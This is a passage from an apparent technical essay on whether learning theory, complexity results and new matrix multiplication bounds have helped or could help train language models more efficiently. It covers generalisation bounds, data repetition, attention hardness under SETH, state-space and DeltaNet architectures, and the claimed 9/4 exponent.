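Progress has therefore come mostly from better compression. By 2022 researchers could guarantee an error rate of at most 40.9% for one ImageNet classifier, according to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025). *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first useful bounds for language models, but they required compressing GPT-2 so heavily that it wrote ungrammatical text.

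In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) counted tokens as examples instead of whole documents, which made n far larger. This let them bound the loss of Meta's LLaMA2 models, which write good text. The guaranteed loss was 4.28 bits per token for the version with 7 billion weights and 6.39 for the version with 70 billion, compared with 14.97 for random guessing. The larger model fits the text better but has a worse guarantee because its file is bigger. The bound covers only new continuations of passages in the data, not new passages.

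Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) tightened the bound in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*. In a typical case they work through, a model is trained on 20 tokens per weight, compressed to 3 bits per weight, and has a training loss of about 2. The bound guarantees that its loss on new tokens is at most about 1.8 higher, but they note that the real gap is extremely small.

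*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the tightest bounds so far. It encodes a model as a record of how to retrain it, instead of describing its weights. A teacher network trains on real text while a student network generates candidate batches of text, and the teacher picks one for the student to train on. Anyone with the student's starting weights and random seed can recreate the trained student from the list of picks. A pick takes few bits when the two networks nearly agree, so the list records only what the student still had to learn. For models trained by the Chinchilla rule, the list takes about one bit per weight, and fewer as models grow. The guarantee therefore improves with size, as real performance does. It applies only to the student, not to the teacher or to a model trained in the ordinary way.

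This is progress on the classical question, but it doesn't save compute. Engineers can find out how well a model does on new text by measuring its loss on text held out from training, which takes very little compute. Even a perfectly tight bound would only give them a number they can already measure.

### Why a single pass leaves little to gain

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out that when a model trains on each batch of text only once, its training loss is already an estimate of its test loss. The loss on each batch is measured just before the model trains on it, so the text is still new to the model. Memorising a batch can't lower the training loss, because the model never sees that batch again.

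Suppose a large model still had a gap of 0.005 and a new theory removed it. In the earlier example of the Chinchilla rule, the loss above the floor was 0.43. The DeepMind scaling law implies that cutting this to 0.425 would help as much as about 8% more compute. That gain would be useful, but smaller than most of the individual improvements that Gundlach and colleagues measured.

A model with a small generalisation gap can still have too little data. In the same example, 0.24 of the loss came from limited data. A method that learned more from each token would reduce that part, and it would also save compute if it took no more operations per token. But a theory that only explains why models don't overfit wouldn't provide such a method.

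### When the text runs out

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year web text grows by 3% and pretraining compute grows fourfold. Under the Chinchilla rule, four times the compute calls for twice as many tokens. After five years at these rates, a company would want 32 times as much text, but the web would have grown by 16%.

Spending the extra compute on a bigger model helps only up to a point. Making the model in the Chinchilla example infinitely large would reduce the loss by 0.19 but leave the 0.24 that comes from limited data. But the scaling law assumes the model sees each token only once, and companies can also train on the same text more than once.

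According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), a 2023 study found that about four passes over the same text work almost as well as fresh text, that worthwhile gains continue to about 16 passes, and that they end at about 40. The study's scaling law gives each repetition less value than the one before. With U different tokens and R repetitions after the first pass, the text is worth

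U + Ur(1 − e^(−R/r))

fresh tokens, where researchers find the constant r by experiment. If r is 15, four passes are worth 3.7 passes of fresh text, 16 passes are worth 10.5, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.

Kim and colleagues found that this law is too optimistic when text is repeated many times, because the loss on new text eventually rises. The 2023 researchers had left out most of the runs in which this happened. The best number of passes also depends on the model. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) extrapolates that four passes are best only for models with about 3 billion weights trained on roughly the amount of text the Chinchilla rule recommends, and that larger models should repeat their text less.

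Kim and colleagues trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion weights on only 200 million tokens to find out what unlimited compute could achieve with fixed data. With the usual settings, the largest model did worse than a model less than half its size. The main remedy was to increase weight decay. The best value for the larger models was about 30 times the standard one, and with it, larger models always did better. Using an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained models, helped further.

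| Method | Estimated best loss | Data the usual method would need to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, with the best size and number of passes | 3.75 | 1× |
| Stronger weight decay, infinitely large model | 3.43 | 2.29× |
| Infinite ensemble of infinitely large models | 3.17 | 5.17× |

The last two rows are extrapolations, and the figure of 5.17 comes from fitting one curve to the limits of other curves. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion weights each, gave the same benefit as 3.75 times as much data.

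These methods save data by using far more compute. The Chinchilla rule pairs 200 million tokens with a model of about 10 million weights, which takes about 1.2 × 10^16 operations to train. If each of the five large models makes 16 passes over the text, in line with the researchers' rule of thumb for ensembles, the total is about 1.3 × 10^20 operations, or 11,000 times as many. This would make sense only for a laboratory that had run out of fresh text and so had few better uses for its chips. The finished model need not take much compute to run. Kim and colleagues trained a single model with 300 million weights on the original text plus text written by an ensemble of eight such models, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

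Good text on specialised subjects can become scarce long before web text as a whole does. When Kim and colleagues continued training a Llama model with 3 billion weights on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, its average score on three mathematics tests was 30.6% with standard settings. Smaller batches raised it to 34.5%, repeating the text raised it to 35.8%, and an ensemble of eight reached 40.6%. Training with standard settings on the full 73 billion tokens gave only 39.2%. The researchers reported a 17.5-fold data saving.

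Theorists studying much simpler regression models had already predicted that larger models never do worse if the regularisation is tuned well, and the language models behaved this way. But the theory didn't specify how much weight decay to use, so Kim and colleagues had to search extensively for the best amount. A formula for the best weight decay, given the model's size and the number of passes, would be a good target for theorists with an automated prover, because they can state the question precisely for simple models.

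The compression bounds are less helpful here. Qiu and colleagues repeated 100 million tokens and found that their guarantee was best after about one pass and then got worse. This correctly predicts that repetition leads to overfitting, but Kim and colleagues' best single models trained for 8 to 16 passes over their 200 million tokens, so an engineer who trained only until the guarantee stopped improving would have finished much too early.

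### Choosing better examples

Selecting data carefully can reduce both the text and the compute a model needs. Suppose a model has to learn a threshold between 0 and 1 from examples labelled "above" or "below". With D random examples, its uncertainty about the threshold is roughly 1/D, so a thousand examples narrow it to about a thousandth. If each example instead falls in the middle of the remaining range, each one halves the uncertainty, and ten examples give about the same precision.

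In 2022 Sorscher and colleagues showed that something similar can happen when researchers discard examples from an existing collection, a practice called data pruning. In a simple model they could analyse mathematically, the error fell exponentially with the number of examples kept, instead of as a power law, if they had a good way of ranking the examples. In their experiments with image classifiers, the error also fell faster than a power law. The theory also implied that researchers should keep the hardest examples when data are plentiful and the easiest when data are scarce.

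Pruning is one of the more promising uses of theory because it changes the shape of the scaling curve, not just a constant. But it works best with a large collection to choose from, so it helps a company less if it is short of text. It also depends on ranking the data well, and engineers have found good rankings of web text mainly by experiment.

### Singular learning theory

The theories above use fairly elementary mathematics, but Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory relies on a deep theorem in algebraic geometry. The theory describes Bayesian learning, in which the learner averages the predictions of every possible setting of the weights instead of choosing one. Settings that make the data more probable get more influence on the average.

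Watanabe proved that with n examples, where n is large, the expected error of such a learner exceeds its floor by about

c/n

as he states in *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (2007). The number c is called the learning coefficient. In a regular model, where different weights always give different predictions and the loss near its minimum is shaped like a bowl, c is half the number of weights. In a singular model it is at most half, and often much less. Neural networks are singular, because many different settings of their weights compute the same function.

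The coefficient c measures how much room there is around the best solutions. The settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill a volume roughly proportional to ε^c when ε is small, so a smaller c means more room. For a bowl-shaped loss with two weights, these settings fill an ellipse whose area is proportional to ε, so c is 1. For the earlier two-weight network with loss ½(ab − 1)², every pair with ab = 1 is a perfect solution, and the settings within ε of the minimum form a thin strip along this curve. The strip's width is proportional to √ε, so c is ½, and the network needs half as many examples as the regular model to get equally close to its floor. A chain of 100 such weights still has c = ½, compared with 50 for a regular model with 100 weights, because only the product of the chain's weights matters.

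Real networks have much more complicated sets of solutions, with many surfaces that cross each other. In 1964 Heisuke Hironaka proved that a suitable change of coordinates can always untangle such crossings. In the new coordinates the loss is locally a product of powers, and mathematicians can read off c from the exponents. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) credits Watanabe with first applying this theorem to learning. It also explains that describing a model takes about c ln n units of information, so a singular model can be compressed much more than its number of weights suggests. This is one possible reason compression bounds work.

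One objection is that engineers train networks with gradient descent, which finds a single setting of the weights. *Math for AI safety* acknowledges that the theory is exact only for Bayesian learning, which averages over all settings. Another objection is that c is very hard to calculate. *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (Kurumadani, 2024) notes that mathematicians have exact values only for particular singular models and no broadly applicable method.

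Supporters respond to both objections by estimating a local version of c around the solution that training found. They sample weights near this solution, favouring those with a low loss, and measure how much higher the loss is on average than at the solution. They then multiply this increase by n/ln n to get the estimate. With a million examples and an average increase of 0.00138, for example, c is about 100. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) argues that this approach is better justified than older measures of how flat the loss is around a solution, because c provably determines the error of a Bayesian learner when n is large.

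The reply works well against the difficulty of calculating c, since the estimate can be made for networks far too large to analyse by hand. It is weaker against the objection about gradient descent, because although the local coefficient describes a solution that gradient descent found, Watanabe's theorem doesn't imply that the solution's error on new data will be c/n.

Large language models also seem to be far from the theorem's conditions. For the Chinchilla example, with 5.8 billion weights and 370 billion tokens, c/n can be at most 0.008, even if every weight counts fully. The loss from limited data is about 30 times as large, and it falls as D^(−0.28), much more slowly than 1/D. Part of the difference may be because tokens aren't independent examples and training isn't Bayesian. The theorem also describes what happens as n goes to infinity, and n may be too small for that limit to apply.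 *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) addresses this last problem with a version for finite amounts of data.

Calculating c for a given model is a precise problem in pure mathematics, so automated provers could probably extend the short list of known values quickly. Those values would interest mathematicians and help researchers test their estimates on small networks. But to save data or compute, engineers would need a similar theorem about gradient descent with realistic amounts of text, and theorists don't yet know what it should assume.

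## Architectures and what proofs say about them

The largest gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured came from switching from LSTMs to Transformers. Theorists have since proved many results about what Transformers and competing architectures can do and the computing resources they need. A few of these results influenced later designs, but most explained existing designs or established their limits.

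### Why attention is expensive on long texts

Attention is the part of a Transformer that lets each token draw on earlier ones. The network computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query q, a key k and a value v. The output for token i is an average of the values,

(e^(qᵢ·k₁)v₁ + e^(qᵢ·k₂)v₂ + …) / (e^(qᵢ·k₁) + e^(qᵢ·k₂) + …)

where qᵢ·kⱼ, the score, multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. If three tokens have scores of 5, 1 and 1, the first gets 96% of the weight.

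Attention computes a score for every pair of query and key, so a text of n tokens requires about n² scores, or about half that in a language model, where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of scores.

Attention's pairwise work is a small share of the compute on short texts. A standard layer of width w has about 12w² weights and uses 24w² operations per token on them. In a text of n tokens, the scores and the averaging add about 2nw operations per token, which is n/(12w) times as much. At a width of 4,096, this pairwise work adds 17% for texts of 8,192 tokens, but for a million tokens it is 20 times the rest. A replacement that needed no compute for this work would therefore give a compute-equivalent gain of only 1.17 when training on the shorter texts. It would help far more with long documents and long chains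 of reasoning.

### A limit on cost, and the assumption under it

If all the scores are close to zero, there is a shortcut. Then e^s is roughly 1 + s, and for values that are single numbers the top of the fraction becomes

(v₁ + v₂ + …) + q·(k₁v₁ + k₂v₂ + …)

Neither bracket depends on the query, so the network can compute both once and reuse them. Larger scores require more terms of the series for e^s, and the number of brackets quickly becomes very large.

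In *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (2023), Josh Alman and Zhao Song found the entry size at which attention becomes hard to approximate quickly. They let the number of entries in each query and key grow in proportion to log n, and divided the scores by that number. If the entries stay well below √(log n), a version of this shortcut approximates attention in nearly linear time. If they can reach a constant multiple of √(log n), no algorithm can approximate attention accurately in time n^c for any fixed c below 2, such as 1.99, unless the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is false.

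SETH concerns puzzles with m on/off switches and a list of rules such as "switch 1 is on or switch 2 is off". It holds that, as the rules are allowed to mention more switches, no method stays much faster than trying all 2^m settings. SETH is linked to attention through a problem called orthogonal vectors (OV). The problem is to decide, given two lists of n vectors of zeros and ones, whether there is a pair, one from each list, that never has a 1 in the same place.

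The reduction from the puzzle to OV splits the m switches into two halves and lists all 2^(m/2) settings of each half. Each setting gets a vector with one entry per rule, which is 0 if the setting already satisfies the rule and 1 if it doesn't. Two settings, one from each half, together solve the puzzle exactly when their vectors are orthogonal. An algorithm that solved OV in time n^1.8 would solve the puzzle in about 2^(0.9m) steps, which would contradict SETH.

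*Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) gives a short reduction from OV to attention, the other half of the link. The queries are the vectors in the first list multiplied by −β, where β is a positive number, and the second list supplies both the keys and the values. For each query, attention then computes an average of the overlaps (the number of places where both vectors have a 1) that heavily favours the smallest. With n vectors in each list, this average exceeds the smallest overlap by at most (ln n)/β. For a million vectors and β = 30, that is at most 0.46, and since overlaps are whole numbers, rounding gives the smallest one exactly. If it is zero for any query, the lists contain an orthogonal pair. A fast algorithm for attention would therefore give a fast algorithm for OV. The reduction needs a large β for the weights to pick out one key in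 a million, which also shows why large entries make attention hard.

In October 2026 SETH fell, or at least OpenAI and Anthropic each announced an algorithm that refutes it. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time for puzzles with m switches and rules of any fixed length as

2^(O(m log log m / √(log m)))

which eventually drops below 2^(0.99m), or any similar bound. OpenAI checked its proof in Lean, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. Three specialists, including the two who first proposed the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis, are helping to organise an independent review, The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports. Brunner and colleagues already call the weaker hypothesis false, but other papers from the same weeks still describe the refutation as a claim.

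Alman and Song's theorem assumes SETH, which is probably false. But the limit still holds if OV is hard, and OV could be hard even if SETH is false. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, points out that the reductions go only one way and that nobody knows how to turn the new algorithms into a fast one for OV. Huang and Chen state the quadratic limit on attention directly under the OV conjecture, for queries whose length grows with n, however slowly.

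Some other results need more repair. *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (2026), published a month before SETH was refuted, rules out efficiently computing even very coarse approximations, but it assumes SETH. *Poly-attention* (2026) also relies partly on SETH for its lower bounds on attention among more than two tokens at once. Both sets of results might be provable from OV instead, since earlier proofs, such as those in *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (2025), already use OV as an intermediate step.

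The OV conjecture has lost its best-known support. Decades of failed attempts to refute it also count for less now, because SETH and the conjecture that finding three numbers that sum to zero takes quadratic time had both survived for decades before they were refuted in the same month. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) disputes another conjecture of this kind. However, Brunner and colleagues note that a version of SETH with no limit on the length of the rules is still open, and the reduction above also works from that version if the vectors can be somewhat longer. Chukhin, who used AI tools substantially, proves without any assumption that circuits of fixed depth can't solve OV much faster than by checking every pair, again for somewhat longer vectors. Ordinary programs aren't restricted to fixed depth, so the quadratic limit now looks likely rather than nearly certain.

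Even if it fell, engineers might not notice. The new algorithm for three numbers takes time n^1.9992, which at a million numbers saves about 1% before counting overheads. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) traces the constants through OpenAI's proof. For puzzles with at most a few rules per switch, the proof guarantees a gain over trying every setting only when the number of switches and rules has more than a billion binary digits. Similarly, for queries of a fixed length d, Huang and Chen compute attention in time of about n^(2 − 2/(k+1)), where k is d/2 rounded down. That is nearly linear for d = 2 or 3. But at d = 128, a common size in language models, a million tokens would take about two-thirds of the quadratic time, and the formula leaves out logarithmic factors that would outweigh the saving.

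The theorem appeared too late to guide much engineering. Researchers had published fast approximations of attention since about 2020, but few large language models adopted them. The most widely used improvement, FlashAttention, computes exactly the same formula while moving less data. DeepSeek's V3.2 model of 2025 shows how engineers work within the limit. A small scoring network that takes little compute compares every pair of tokens, and full attention is then computed over only the 2,048 best matches for each query. The scoring step is still quadratic, but with a much smaller constant, which the theorem does not restrict.

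### What a fixed number of layers can compute

A ball is hidden under the first of five cups in a row, and the task is to work out where it ends up after a long list of swaps (first and third, second and fifth, and so on). A person follows the swaps in order. A Transformer processes the whole list at once and has only a fixed number of layers in which to combine the swaps.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made this precise in 2022. They proved that if a Transformer's numbers have about log n bits each, circuits of a class called TC⁰ can compute everything the Transformer computes in one pass. These circuits have a fixed depth and a number of gates that grows only as a power of n, and a gate may take a majority vote of its inputs. Most theorists believe TC⁰ circuits can't follow the cups through arbitrarily long lists, though nobody has proved it. The argument doesn't use SETH, so October's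 results don't affect it.

The limit is less restrictive in practice than it sounds. A network can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so a million swaps take only 20 rounds. A model with 60 layers has enough depth to do this in principle, though training may not find the method.

Step-by-step reasoning removes the limit. If the model writes down the order of the cups after every swap, each new token passes through all the layers again and can build on what the model has already written. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a Transformer allowed a number of written steps that grows as a power of n can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in time that also grows as a power of n. This is a satisfying explanation of why written reasoning helps, but it came after Google researchers had tried the method and reported, in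 2021 and early 2022, that models gave better answers when they wrote out their working.

### From HiPPO to Mamba

The best case for theory in architecture design begins with this question. If a network must read a long signal one entry at a time and can keep only N numbers, which N numbers best preserve what it has read?

Albert Gu, Tri Dao and colleagues answered it in 2020 with HiPPO. They fit a polynomial to everything the network has read so far and store its N coefficients. With N = 1, the best fit is a constant, the average of the past, and the network can update it with

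c ← c + (x − c)/t

when entry x arrives at step t. A second coefficient records the overall slope, and further ones record finer shape. The general update multiplies the stored coefficients by a fixed table of numbers, which Gu and colleagues derived exactly. Nobody would have found that table by trial and error.

S4, published by Gu and others in 2021, is a layer built around this table. Because the update is linear, S4 can process a whole training text in parallel, which an LSTM can't. On a test where the network reads images of handwritten digits one pixel at a time, replacing a random table with HiPPO's raised accuracy from 60% to 98%.

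The theory was already coming loose, though. S4 dropped the division by t, so the proof that its memory was optimal no longer applied, and Gu and colleagues supplied a new interpretation only in 2022. Other work that year kept just the diagonal of a table like HiPPO's and lost little accuracy. Mamba, which Gu and Dao published in 2023, lets the current token decide how much to remember. In the simplest case its update is

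h ← (1 − g)h + gx

where the network computes g from the token x. This is a gate of the kind LSTMs had used for decades. In Mamba's own tests on text, a random starting table worked about as well as one descended from HiPPO, and Mamba-2 reduced the table to a single number for each head. So the polynomial theory had almost gone by the time these models could compete on language. What survived was the linear update, and with it the parallel training.

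A counting argument explains why engineers then put attention back. A memory of b bits has at most 2^b states, so it can't reproduce every possible text of L tokens unless b is at least L times the number of bits per token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token takes about 17 bits, so storing 100,000 random tokens takes about 1.7 million bits. Attention avoids this limit by storing a key and a value for every token, which is also why it needs so much memory.

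Hybrid models use both kinds of layer. In 2024, NVIDIA compared models with 8 billion weights, trained on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. Pure Mamba models did worse than Transformers at copying and at learning from examples in the prompt. A hybrid in which 7% of the layers were attention beat the Transformer by 2.65 points on average over twelve standard tests, and NVIDIA predicted that it would generate text up to eight times as fast. The counting argument implies that some attention helps with exact recall, but the 7% figure came from experiments.

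### A theorem that changed a design

Several newer hybrids use a layer called Gated DeltaNet in place of Mamba. Its memory is a table S that should return the value v when multiplied by the key k. Each token corrects the table's current error:

S ← S − β(Sk − v)kᵀ

This is one step of gradient descent on the squared error, with β as the learning rate. The gate also shrinks S a little at each step. If k has length 1, the update multiplies whatever the table stored along k by 1 − β. Designers normally kept β between 0 and 1.

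In 2024 Merrill and colleagues proved that Mamba also belongs to TC⁰, so carrying a memory from token to token doesn't help it track the cups. Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues then proved that the restriction on β is partly responsible for the limits of layers like DeltaNet. A memory that each token can only shrink can't record whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. With β = 2 the factor becomes −1, and the layer can flip a sign. It can also swap two cups. If k is 1/√2 at one position, −1/√2 at another and 0 elsewhere, the update exactly exchanges the entries at those two positions.

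Here a proof identified a specific fault and a repair that needs almost no extra compute. The gain on real text is less clear. Grazzi and colleagues found that models with 1.3 billion weights did about as well overall with the wider range as without it, and showed some promise on code and mathematics.

Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, uses Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers and attention in the fourth, and Alibaba kept this pattern in Qwen3.5 in February 2026. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear uses the same ratio with a layer related to Gated DeltaNet. Moonshot reported up to 75% less memory for keys and values, as one would expect if three-quarters of the layers no longer store them, and up to six times faster generation at a million tokens. MiniMax's first large open model used a linear form of attention in seven of every eight layers, but its M2 model of October 2025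 returned to full attention because the company had found weaknesses in multi-step reasoning that no theorem had predicted and that showed up only at larger scale.

### Designs found by experiment

Theory contributed much less to mixture-of-experts layers. Such a layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token. Only the highest-scoring few run, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score. The idea dates from 1991. Google's Switch Transformer of 2021 used one expert per token and trained up to seven times as fast as a comparable dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token). Engineers had to add a penalty or other correction because the router otherwise sends most tokens to the same few experts.

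Moonshot's Kimi K2 uses only 32 billion of its trillion weights for each token, choosing 8 of 384 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer. If every stored weight were as useful as a weight in a dense model, this would save a factor of about 31 in compute. Measured gains are smaller, and the estimates described earlier range from 2 to 20. Moonshot found that choosing 8 experts from 64 took 1.69 times as much compute as choosing 8 from 384 to reach the same loss, but choosing 8 from 256 took only 1.15 times as much. Moonshot got these figures by fitting scaling laws to training runs, and a theory that predicted how the gain levels off as experts are added could replace some of those runs.

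Gated activations have even less theory behind them. SwiGLU, the gated version of an ordinary layer, multiplies its input by two tables instead of one, applies the nonlinear function to one result, and multiplies that by the other result entry by entry. Noam Shazeer tried several such variants in 2020, found that they lowered the loss, and attributed their success to "divine benevolence". Most large open models now use SwiGLU, although Gundlach and colleagues measured only a modest gain from it.

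### Whether more proofs would find a successor

A theorem about what architectures can compute may rank them in the wrong order. An LSTM can track five cups through any number of swaps, because it updates a nonlinear memory after each one. By this standard it beats the Transformer, but it did much worse in training, partly because it has to read one token at a time and so wastes chips built to do thousands of things at once. To rank designs correctly, a theorem would have to compare the loss they reach on real text for the same compute, and theorists can't yet state the assumptions it would need.

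Proofs are better at rejecting candidate architectures. Whether a proposed memory layer can track swaps and how many bits it needs to recall a list are precise questions, and an automated prover could probably answer them for hundreds of layers in a week. This would save only a modest amount of time, because researchers can already train a small network on the same task in minutes, and that test also shows whether gradient descent finds the solution. The expensive failures, like MiniMax's, appear only in large models, and no current theorem about architectures predicts them.

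Finding exact algorithms seems a better use of automated mathematics. Researchers proposed the DeltaNet layer in 2021, but its updates had to run one after another, so training was too slow for large models. In 2024 Songlin Yang and colleagues sped it up by rewriting a long product of updates with an identity from 1980s numerical linear algebra. This let chips process whole blocks of text at once without changing what the layer computes, so engineers could test it at scale. "Find a parallel algorithm for this update" is a precise request, and anyone can check the answer. Researchers have probably dismissed other layers only because nobody knew how to train them quickly. An AI system that found fast algorithms for those layers would give engineers new candidates. Engineers would still have to train these candidates to find out whether any beats the Transformer.

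## Faster matrix multiplication in theory and in practice

Most of the arithmetic in training a neural network goes into multiplying matrices, the tables of numbers that hold the network's weights and the data passing through it. A faster way of multiplying them could make training cheaper without changing the architecture, the optimiser or the data. In October 2026 OpenAI published the largest theoretical improvement in more than thirty years, and this result is a good test of whether great theorems speed up AI directly.

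### Seven multiplications instead of eight

Take two matrices, one with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the other with rows (e, f) and (g, h). Their product has rows (ae + bg, af + bh) and (ce + dg, cf + dh), so the schoolbook method needs eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found that seven are enough:

- M₁ = (a + d)(e + h)
- M₂ = (c + d)e
- M₃ = a(f − h)
- M₄ = d(g − e)
- M₅ = (a + b)h
- M₆ = (c − a)(e + f)
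- M₇ = (b − d)(g + h)

The first row of the answer is then (M₁ + M₄ − M₅ + M₇, M₃ + M₅) and the second is (M₂ + M₄, M₁ − M₂ + M₃ + M₆). For example, M₃ + M₅ is af − ah + ah + bh, and the ah terms cancel to leave af + bh.

This takes 18 additions and subtractions instead of 4, so it is a poor way to multiply matrices this small. But the letters can also stand for matrices, because the formulas never swap the order of a product. We can therefore cut two large matrices into quarters, multiply the quarters with seven products, and compute each of those products the same way. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, ten rounds of halving need 7¹⁰ multiplications, or about 282 million, instead of 8¹⁰, or about 1.07 billion. For n × n matrices, the number of multiplications grows as n^2.81, since log₂ 7 is about 2.81.

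The matrix multiplication exponent, written ω, is the smallest power of n that the number of operations for multiplying two n × n matrices can reach or get arbitrarily close to, using any method. It can't be below 2, because the answer has n² entries. The exponent ignores constant factors, so a method that takes 10³⁰ × n^2.25 operations counts as equal to one that takes 3 × n^2.25.

### The upper bound of 9/4

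By 2026 researchers had lowered the bound on ω to about 2.371. On 2 October OpenAI lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25, for matrices of complex numbers. Its proof starts from polynomials, whose products take surprisingly little computation. To multiply p + qz by r + sz, we need pr, qs and ps + qr, and the last equals (p + q)(r + s) − pr − qs, so three multiplications are enough instead of four. In general, polynomials with a and b coefficients need only a + b − 1 multiplications instead of ab. Multiplying one number by a list of numbers is both the simplest polynomial product and the simplest matrix product. So if we can break one large polynomial product into many small ones with little computation, we can also multiply matrices with little computation.

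Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, shows how to do the breaking. Suppose we want to multiply one polynomial A by c + 1 others, P₁, P₂ and so on. We multiply A by the c differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃, … instead, shift the results and add them up:

A(P₁ − zP₂) + zA(P₂ − zP₃) + … = AP₁ − z^c AP_(c+1)

The middle terms cancel. If c is large enough, the two remaining products occupy different powers of z, so we can read off AP₁ and then work out the others in turn. OpenAI's construction also fits part of another product into the empty powers between those two products. We therefore get c + 2 results from c multiplications, although each difference has one more coefficient than the polynomials we started with.

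If all the polynomials have c/3 coefficients, the inputs grow by a factor of 1 + 3/c and the number of results by 1 + 2/c. Pass applies the trick to polynomials in many variables, where the gains multiply, and gets exponents as close as he likes to

1.5 × ln(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / ln(1 + 2/c)

For large c the ratio of logarithms approaches 3/2, so the formula approaches 1.5 × 1.5 = 9/4. At c = 10 it gives 2.37, roughly the old record. With c = 10 and only eight variables, the scheme starts from 10⁸ polynomial products, and it needs many more variables to get close to 2.37.

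OpenAI's proof is 13 pages long and doesn't construct an algorithm. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the October release, quotes it as offering "no competitive finite matrix size". Pass constructs an algorithm, but he calls it "galactic", computer scientists' term for one that is useful only on extremely large inputs, and says its hidden constants are enormous.

The bound looks solid. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) proved it for every field (a number system with the four arithmetic operations) in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) proved the same result with a different main tool in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, and *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) adds a version with integer coefficients.

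Amanov and colleagues also improved the bounds for long, thin matrices. They showed that multiplying an n-by-√n matrix by a √n-by-n one takes only about n² operations, ignoring factors that grow more slowly than any power of n. Attention multiplies matrices of this shape when it compares every query with every key, and this is the part of a Transformer that takes the most computation for long texts. For a million tokens with queries of length 128, well below √n = 1,000, the schoolbook method takes 128n² multiplications. In principle, the theorem could reduce this work by a factor of up to 128, but the hidden constants are again an obstacle in practice.

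### The November lower bound

On 24 November OpenAI released a 111-page preprint arguing that 9/4 is also a lower bound on ω, which would make ω exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected ω to be 2 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). The best earlier lower bounds showed only that a constant multiple of n² multiplications, such as 2.5n², is necessary, and they do not rule out an exponent of 2. Scott Aaronson was most surprised by the prospect of proving any exponent above 2, according to Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*.

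The proof is by contradiction and uses networks that check whether a list contains any repeated words. If someone could multiply matrices with an exponent below 9/4, repeating the same trick would compress these networks below a separately proved minimum size.

The claim concerns formal arithmetic circuits, which are programs that treat the matrix entries as variables, use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and produce an exact formula for every entry of the product. The limit also applies to methods that can approximate the product to any desired accuracy, because allowing them leaves ω unchanged, as Amanov and colleagues note. But the claim doesn't cover methods that allow a fixed error or that exploit patterns in particular matrices, such as a large share of zeros. Both may suit neural networks, which tolerate small errors.

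The Lean proof establishes the exponent for programs without division. OpenAI's documentation states this restriction, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică veche*, but Kasanmascheff writes that the formal result also covers division. The difference hardly affects the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 that divisions can't lower it over infinite fields. The preprint also claims that for every n ≥ 2, a circuit needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, however many additions it uses. OpenAI lists that bound as unformalised. In an AI-assisted audit organised by Carlos Toledo, three proof checkers accepted the encoded proof for programs without division. Maier read the formal statement and found it short and readable, which makes a mistake in it less likely.

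Ryan Williams of MIT and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed that the preprint implies a result it doesn't present as a main one, according to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026). The result is that a circuit built from ordinary logic gates needs a number of gates that grows faster than the length of a list to check the list for repeats. Researchers had been trying to prove a bound of this kind since the early 1970s. Zamir is confident that the result is correct and thinks it may matter more than the matrix result, though mathematicians had not formally reviewed it as of 4 December. He also found the paper confusing and badly written, and wondered whether anyone at OpenAI had checked it before publication.

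In *Tensor Degenerations for Matrix Multiplication*, Sun (2026) makes the rival claim that ω is 2. This paper and OpenAI's already disagree about the border rank for matrices with 32 rows, which is the number of multiplications needed if a scheme only has to approximate the answer to any desired accuracy. Sun claims that it is at most 2,048. OpenAI's lower bound for n rows is n^(9/4), as Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че е решена десетилетна математическа загадка за умножението на матрици* reports, which is about 2,435 for 32 rows. At least one of them must be wrong. Sun's scheme for 32 rows is a finite set of formulas, so anyone who writes it out can test it by computer. If it works, OpenAI's lower bound is false. Until somebody runs that test, the Lean proof makes OpenAI's answer much more likely.

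### What the exponents promise at realistic sizes

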